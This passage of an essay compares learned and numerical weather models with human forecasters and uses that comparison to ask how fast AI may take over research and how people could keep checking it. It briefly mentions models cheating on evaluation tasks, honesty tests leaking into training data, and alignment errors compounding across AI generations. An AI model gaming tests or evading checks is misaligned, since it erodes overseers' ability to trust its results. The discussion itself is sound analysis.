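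Finally, a forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it. A hurricane warning doesn't alter the storm's path, though it may save lives, which would make a forecast of deaths harder to score.

### Weather outside the record

The atmosphere's laws are fixed, but as the climate warms, many places reach temperatures they have never had before. A numerical model calculates the weather on such a day with the same equations it uses for any other, while a learned model relies only on patterns in past weather.

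In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Science Advances, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether this matters. They looked for temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the record for that calendar month at a given point on land. The records came from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period the learned models had trained on. They found 162,751 new heat records in 2020, though one heat wave can produce many records at neighboring points. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution numerical model.

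The learned models mostly beat HRES over all the weather of 2020, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They also tended to make errors on the same events, so averaging them would help less than averaging independent forecasts.

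Six months later, the study's lead author helped write a paper that makes the result look less decisive. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, repeated the comparison for 2022 with several scores. The main score in the April study counted only the occasions when a record fell, so it ignored false alarms. A model that predicted a record every day could do well on it. (Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem and ran other checks, which also favored HRES.)

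The miss and false-alarm rates in the newer paper imply these figures for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (numerical) | 53 | 47 | 99 | 0.27 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 | 0.24 |

HRES caught nearly twice as many records as either learned model but raised far more false alarms. Its threat score was slightly higher than theirs. It did considerably worse than the learned models at longer ranges on another score, which can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

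The learned models miss records partly because training to minimize squared error pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, as it does with rain. If there is a one-in-five chance of 104°F and a four-in-five chance of 94°F, the average is 96°F, so the model won't forecast a record of 102°F even if it has learned the one-in-five chance correctly. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, and that most of the difference in scores came from how often the models predicted them.

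An ensemble avoids this problem because some of its runs can reach 104°F. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's numerical ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the numerical ensemble's, while post-processing improved the numerical ensemble by only 14%. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every run in the raw numerical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones.

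These results cover one year and one variable, and they depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Two standard datasets, both from the European Centre, contained 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 but shared only 317,268. The learned ensembles led when checked against the second dataset, but that lead mostly disappeared against the first. They also led by 7–19% when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which makes the lead more believable.

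For heat, the newer learned ensembles seem to have overcome much of the weakness that the April study found. Strong winds remain a problem. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the model behind WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. It predicted storm positions better than the numerical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but still made the peak winds too weak. According to Local 10, the European Centre's learned model predicted hurricane tracks very well that year but showed essentially no skill on intensity.

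### Storms that turn suddenly

A storm can also be unusual because of its path. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 storms in the northwest Pacific from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their tracks. They then compared the errors of Pangu-Weather with those of the European Centre's numerical model:

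| Type of track | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Looping | 7 | 32.9% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |

Rarity alone can't explain this, because looping storms were the rarest and Pangu-Weather had its biggest lead on them. Xu and colleagues think the difference comes from what steers the storm. Pangu-Weather predicts large-scale winds well, and these steered the looping storms more strongly. Sudden turns tend to happen when large-scale winds are weak and the storm's inner structure, which Pangu-Weather reproduces poorly, matters more. This explanation is plausible but rests on 21 unusual storms.

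#### Whether people do better

Xu and colleagues compared human forecasters with the models on only one storm, Typhoon Khanun in 2023, which made two sharp turns within five days near Japan's Ryukyu Islands. These are the average track errors for forecasts one to five days ahead:

| Forecast of Khanun's track | Average error |
|---|---|
| Chinese regional numerical model | 115 km |
| European Centre's numerical model | 152 km |
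| Pangu-Weather | 181 km |
| Human forecasters at three agencies | 197 km |

The human forecasters did worst, even though they could consult numerical models. At one to two days their errors were 77–83 km, compared with 58 km for Pangu-Weather. By day five the gap had almost closed because Pangu-Weather's errors grew faster. The comparison isn't quite fair, since many human forecasts were missing from the archive and the two sets don't fully match.

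Human forecasters did better with Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, which was similarly hard to predict because steering winds were weak and the models disagreed widely. According to NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, the official forecast four days before landfall was off by 11 nautical miles, and the official forecasts beat nearly all the models. Google DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecasts or slightly better.

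Forecasters can also outperform the models in difficult cases and still do badly. Over 2023–2025 they correctly predicted more episodes of rapid intensification than the model guidance did, but *New Publication*, a notice from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that such episodes made their Atlantic intensity forecasts less accurate in 2025. The networks that Azizi and colleagues trained on forecasters' discussions also had trouble when storms strengthened quickly, and their 90% prediction intervals contained the true outcome less than 90% of the time in those cases.

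People often claim that human experience helps most with extreme weather, but they seldom measure how much it helps. In ERR News' *Weatherman*, the head of Estonia's Environmental Agency says that machine-learning models are weak on extreme weather and that human expertise improves forecasts by 10–18%. That figure compares model forecasts with and without a person's input, and it isn't specific to extreme weather. He doesn't name the score or the study behind it.

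Another reason to doubt the claim is that a forecaster with a 30-year career has seen only 30 years of weather, mostly in one region, while these learned models trained on about 40 years of weather from the whole world. An event missing from the models' training data is probably outside the forecaster's experience too. The forecaster may still understand the physics well enough to predict the event, but a numerical model can apply the physics in far more detail. When learned models failed on record-breaking weather and sudden turns, a numerical model did better. Most research has no such fallback, because nobody has equations that calculate whether a study's conclusion is right.

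### How research questions change

Some research, like weather forecasting, studies things governed by fixed laws. A chemical reaction will work the same way next year as it does now. But AI researchers study systems that companies keep replacing, so a method for detecting deception in today's models may fail on next year's, even if nobody made a mistake in developing it.

Researchers also move on once they have answered a question. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's high every day, but a mathematician who has proved a theorem starts on another one, which makes it hard to collect decades of scores on the same research task.

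Results also change later research. If researchers publish a test of honesty, its questions may end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has seen the answers. A good published method changes what others try next, as it did when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy.

#### Benchmarks that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

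The two scores come from different problem sets. The original set had 50 problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 had 43, after Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This difference explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

A saturated benchmark also can't measure what people add to AI. Someone working with a model that scores 97.6% can raise the score by at most 2.4 points, however good their ideas are.

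Other benchmarks fail because their questions leak or their marking is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of them in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code could therefore lose 16 percentage points or more.

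Forecasters' yardsticks last much longer, because a model can't have seen tomorrow's temperature in training.

### Whether AI can keep up with new questions

Changing questions may protect researchers from automation less than they seem to, because the same methods recur across questions. A biologist and an economist study different things, but both run regressions, look for confounding causes and check whether a result holds under a different analysis. A single language model can help both of them with these tasks, whereas a learned weather model predicts only the weather.

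The rapid turnover of benchmarks supports this view. Experts wrote the Tier 4 problems to be too hard for AI. In July 2025 AI could not solve most of them, but fourteen months later it could.

Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had happened in other regions. A research question can likewise be new to one field but resemble a question that another field has already answered.

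A benchmark problem specifies what counts as an answer, but much of research is working out what would count as one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could run hundreds of experiments on an unfamiliar question, yet they dropped promising ideas after weak tests. From the little evidence available, methods seem to carry over to new questions better than the judgment about when to trust them.

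How much protection people get depends on how quickly AI catches up. Suppose that each year 10% of research work moves to new kinds of question on which people start out ahead, and that AI takes three years to overtake them on each kind. At any time, people then lead on roughly

$$10\% \text{ per year} \times 3 \text{ years} = 30\%$$

of the work. If AI needs only six months, they lead on 5%. In routine forecasting hardly any of the questions change, so even slow improvement eventually leaves people with almost no lead.

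### The limit that chaos sets

Weather prediction has a limit that applies to people and computers alike. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week estimate of this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model doubled every five days.

If errors simply doubled every five days, halving the starting error would always add five days to the forecast, and there would be no fixed limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at smaller scales grow faster, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. If the first halving gains five days, the next two and a half, and so on, all the halvings together gain no more than ten days.

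The exact limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is uncertain. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions, using the weather that followed as a guide. This cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for up to 33 days. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21%, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The experiment suggests that a two-week limit may be too pessimistic, but forecasters can't use the method because it requires knowing the outcome.

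A limit like this restricts how much a model can outperform a person. Suppose the best possible forecast for a day two weeks away misses by 7°F on average, and quoting the normal temperature for the date misses by 8°F. Someone with no forecasting skill can then quote the normal temperature and have an average error only 14% larger than a perfect model's.

Nobody knows of an equivalent limit for research. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve certain problems, but we can infer little from this about how good AI could become at designing drugs or finding flaws in an argument. AI could therefore outperform researchers by a much wider margin than weather models can outperform forecasters. Without a known limit, useful questions may also never run out, but people would benefit from this as researchers only if they could still help answer them.

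## Decades of gradual improvement compared with the pace of AI

Weather forecasts improved slowly. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. At that rate, over a 30-year career, a forecaster would see the seven-day forecast become as good as the four-day forecast had been in their first year.

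The pace is different on other measures. Buizza (2017) estimates in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* that ensemble forecasts have improved by about two days per decade. For Atlantic hurricanes, Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in official track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, which works out to nearly 7% a year.

New methods also spread slowly. One of the most important was 4D-Var, a form of data assimilation that finds the starting conditions that best fit observations made over several hours. It took more than ten years to develop and first put into use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted it in 1997, followed by the French, British, Japanese and Canadian services between 2000 and 2005 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009.

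### What slow change allowed

Weather forecasting improved gradually over decades, so a weather service could run a new system beside the old one and score both on the same days before relying on the new one. Forecasters had years to learn where a model tended to go wrong and could teach this to new colleagues.

When change is gradual, a forecasting office could also do much of its adapting through retirement. An office of 20 forecasters with 30-year careers replaces about two people every three years. Over 30 years it refills every post once, and it can hire people who already know the current tools. If the same change took two years, only one or two forecasters would retire in that time, and nearly everyone else would have to retrain or leave.

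Weather services had time to adjust, but they didn't always use it well. National Weather Service forecasters were still editing routine forecasts by hand in 2018, long after simple averages of model output had begun to match their accuracy.

### Learned weather models as a test of faster change

Learned weather models moved from research into daily use much faster than 4D-Var did:

| Date | Step |
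|---|---|
| 2022–23 | The first competitive models appear, including FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast |
| February 2024 | ECMWF's archive of forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, begins |
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS becomes operational |
| Late June 2025 | The National Hurricane Center starts using learned models in operations |
| 1 July 2025 | The ensemble version of AIFS becomes operational |
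| 17 December 2025 | NOAA launches three systems that use learned models |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind's model is in several hurricane consensus aids |

According to *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025), the early AI models performed as well as or better than numerical models when each produced a single forecast. ECMWF put its own AI model into operation within about three years of the first of these AI models, after running it experimentally for some months (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA took less than four years. Its new single-forecast model uses up to 99.7% less computing than its numerical counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

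NOAA could move quickly partly because it started with a model from Google DeepMind. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that they fine-tuned this model, which means they gave the already trained network further training. The learned models also depended on decades of slower work, because they were trained on reconstructions of past weather that scientists had made with numerical models. A field without such a record might not be able to move this quickly.

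insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, NOAA's learned ensemble extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the numerical one. At the earlier pace of a day per decade, that gain would have taken about eight to ten years, or four to five years at Buizza's rate for ensembles.

The pattern is similar for hurricane forecasts. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's four-day track forecasts missed by an average of 56.7 nautical miles, compared with 77.8 for the official forecasts of the same storms. Official errors at that range had roughly halved since 2001. At that rate, forecasters would need about eleven years to cut their errors by the further 27% needed to match the model's 2025 accuracy. This estimate is rough because the comparison covers only 66 forecasts from one season.

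Developers can also fix a learned model's weakness quickly. After ECMWF's learned model did badly on hurricane intensity in 2025, its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on that year's storms, Local 10 reports. The correction doesn't yet apply to the ensemble, which hurricane forecasters rely on more. A forecaster who learned in 2025 to ignore this model's intensity forecasts may have to unlearn that by 2027.

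### Whether forecasters' duties changed as quickly

Forecasters' main duties seem to have changed much less than their tools. Specialists at the National Hurricane Center still issue an official forecast every six hours. ECMWF and NOAA run their learned models alongside the numerical ones, so the new models have mostly added to the guidance forecasters compare before issuing a forecast.

Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, describes 2024 and 2025 as years of learning about the new tools and building trust in them (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, 2026). He says the number of tools is growing faster than at any time in his career. Asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters, he answers with "a resounding 'no'".

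ECMWF trained operational forecasters through a three-part webinar series in November 2025, nine months after AIFS became operational. The series attracted forecasters from more than 100 countries, which suggests that many wanted help. Norcross (2026) writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the 2025 hurricane season, forecasters didn't know how much weight to give DeepMind's predictions.

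Forecasters may still be giving AI models too little weight. Through the first week of September 2026, five-day track forecasts from DeepMind's model were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, although the forecasters could see the model's output. Some of this gap is deliberate, because the hurricane center accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts consistent. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii that month, the model had much smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

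The automated aids have changed unevenly too. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026), updated in June, lists DeepMind's model in the simple consensus aids for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds, but not among the inputs to HCCA, which also corrects for each model's past errors. The center gives no reason, but one season of errors is little data for a correction.

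Official descriptions of the human advantage have changed more slowly than the scores. According to the same page, official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model, and Hogsett makes a similar claim. Both claims fit the longer record but not the center's track scores for 2025.

This account of duties relies on managers' statements and the forecast schedule, which can't show how specialists spend their shifts. Still, it suggests that a model can become better than people at a task well before their employer reorganizes the job. The delay may be shorter for researchers at AI companies, because those companies build the tools and can start using them the same day.

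### How quickly AI is improving at research tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the pace of AI. Clark gives estimates that rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. This is ten and a half doublings, or roughly one every four months.

Forecast range grew by a similar amount each decade, while the time horizon multiplies, so the two trends can't be compared directly. For someone whose job is at stake, the more useful comparison is how long a model takes to catch up. For rain, the American global weather model was about 13 years behind forecasters in 2012. If a researcher's advantage lies in tasks that take a 40-hour week, a model with a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months will reach that length in

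$$4 \text{ months} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{40}{12}\right) \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

This assumes that the trend continues and that the researcher's tasks resemble METR's, which are mostly well-specified coding problems. A model with a 40-hour horizon would also fail half of the 40-hour tasks, and someone would have to identify the failures.

Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 isn't unreasonable. METR may not be able to confirm such a result, because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Checking it would take a new set of much longer tasks.

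Some errors in the estimates have little effect on the trend. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which sets a four-month doubling trend back by only about six weeks. The choice of how to score cheating matters much more, since the two ways of scoring it for GPT-5.6 Sol gave horizons that differed by a factor of 24, or about 18 months of the trend.

AI has improved as quickly on tests of narrower tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results from its published code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But a computer can mark these answers, and AI should be expected to improve fastest on research tasks that can be marked this way.

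#### Evidence that research itself has sped up less

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this measures only how fast the company handed work over to Claude. If Claude takes over a task and does it in the same time as a person did, the share rises but the research goes no faster.

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled, but credited AI with only about 80% of the increase. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The two findings are close, given how uncertain METR's estimate was.

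In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, interprets OpenAI's results as showing that its models' performance on real research tasks is flat. These tasks are closer to researchers' work than most benchmarks are. If he is right, the rapid rise in time horizons overstates how quickly AI is catching up with researchers.

AI has clearly improved faster at scored tasks than weather models did at forecasting, but it is much less certain that AI has improved that quickly at research as a whole.

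### When AI helps to build its successor

Weather models help improve later ones a little. 4D-Var, a method for estimating the current state of the atmosphere, combines new observations with the previous short-range forecast, so a more accurate model gives the next forecast a more accurate starting point. Numerical models also provided the training data for machine-learning models. But people still had to design each new model.

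An AI system that does AI research could shorten the work on the next system, which could then shorten the work on the one after that. Suppose that a new generation takes 12 months to develop, and that each generation cuts the development time of the next by 20%. Ten generations then take

$$12 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^9) \approx 54 \text{ months}$$

instead of 120. Now suppose that six of the 12 months go on training runs and tests that AI can't shorten. Only the other six months shrink, and ten generations take about 87 months. The feedback is just as strong on the work that AI can speed up, but most of the gain has gone.

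These cases would be hard to tell apart early on. After two generations, the faster case is only about ten weeks ahead of having no feedback. The lack of a sustained doubling at Anthropic is therefore evidence against very strong feedback so far, but it doesn't rule out moderate feedback that builds up later.

The loop can also pass on mistakes. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If the errors accumulate, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If people caught nine out of ten errors in each generation, accuracy would still be about 95% after 500 generations.

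Weather services correct their forecasting errors using new observations, but correcting AI research that is hard to check depends on people who can still recognize the errors.

### A transition of two years instead of thirty

A doctorate takes about five years. If AI took over most of a field's research within two years, a student who started when the change began would graduate three years after it ended, trained for work that people no longer did. If the change took thirty years instead, six successive groups of students could train during it, and each could learn the current tools from people who had used the previous ones.

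Researchers would also have less time to learn how far to trust each model. A forecaster who improved on the guidance by 0.2°F needed 400 days of scores to show that the gain wasn't luck. If a new model arrives every four months, there are only about 120 days of scores for each. The smallest gain that would pass the same test is then

$$2 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 0.37\text{°F}$$

A person could improve on every model by 0.2°F and never have enough data to prove it for any of them. In research, an answer may take a year to arrive, so people would be learning about a model that was already three versions old. Some lessons would carry over if the new model had similar faults, but nobody would know in advance which ones.

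Hurricane forecasters already face a mild version of this. During their second season using DeepMind's model, DeepMind was running an experimental successor. Hogsett says researchers are still working out why learned models produce the forecasts they do, and expects a more complete answer in a few years. In a two-year transition, that answer would come too late to help people decide what to hand over.

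One advantage of fast automation is that most of the people who learned to do the research themselves would still be there at the end. Suppose a lab has 100 experienced reviewers, 5% leave each year, and nobody new gets enough practice to replace them. The lab would have about 90 left after two years and 21 after thirty. A lab that automated its research in two years would therefore have plenty of people able to check the results at first.

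The shortage would come later. After ten years the lab would have 60 reviewers, many of whom hadn't run an experiment of their own for most of that time. It isn't clear how much skill they would lose, since even forecasters' loss of skill is poorly measured. But the lab could easily put off training replacements, because it would seem to have enough reviewers when it finished automating.

Replacements could be trained on projects reserved for people working without AI. A trainee who spent one day a week on them would get about 250 days of practice in five years, compared with 1,250 for a full-time researcher. Trainees could also work through finished projects, deciding what to do at each stage before seeing what happened. They would get feedback in an afternoon that originally took a year, but the projects would involve older AI systems, which might fail in different ways from current ones.

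Labs could also keep an older system running, as forecasters do. A forecaster who doubts a learned model can compare it with a numerical model, which works differently. An AI lab could have people repeat a random sample of the newest system's research, with help from earlier models if needed. These checks would cost money and delay some decisions, so a lab racing a competitor would be tempted to drop them just when its research was changing fastest.
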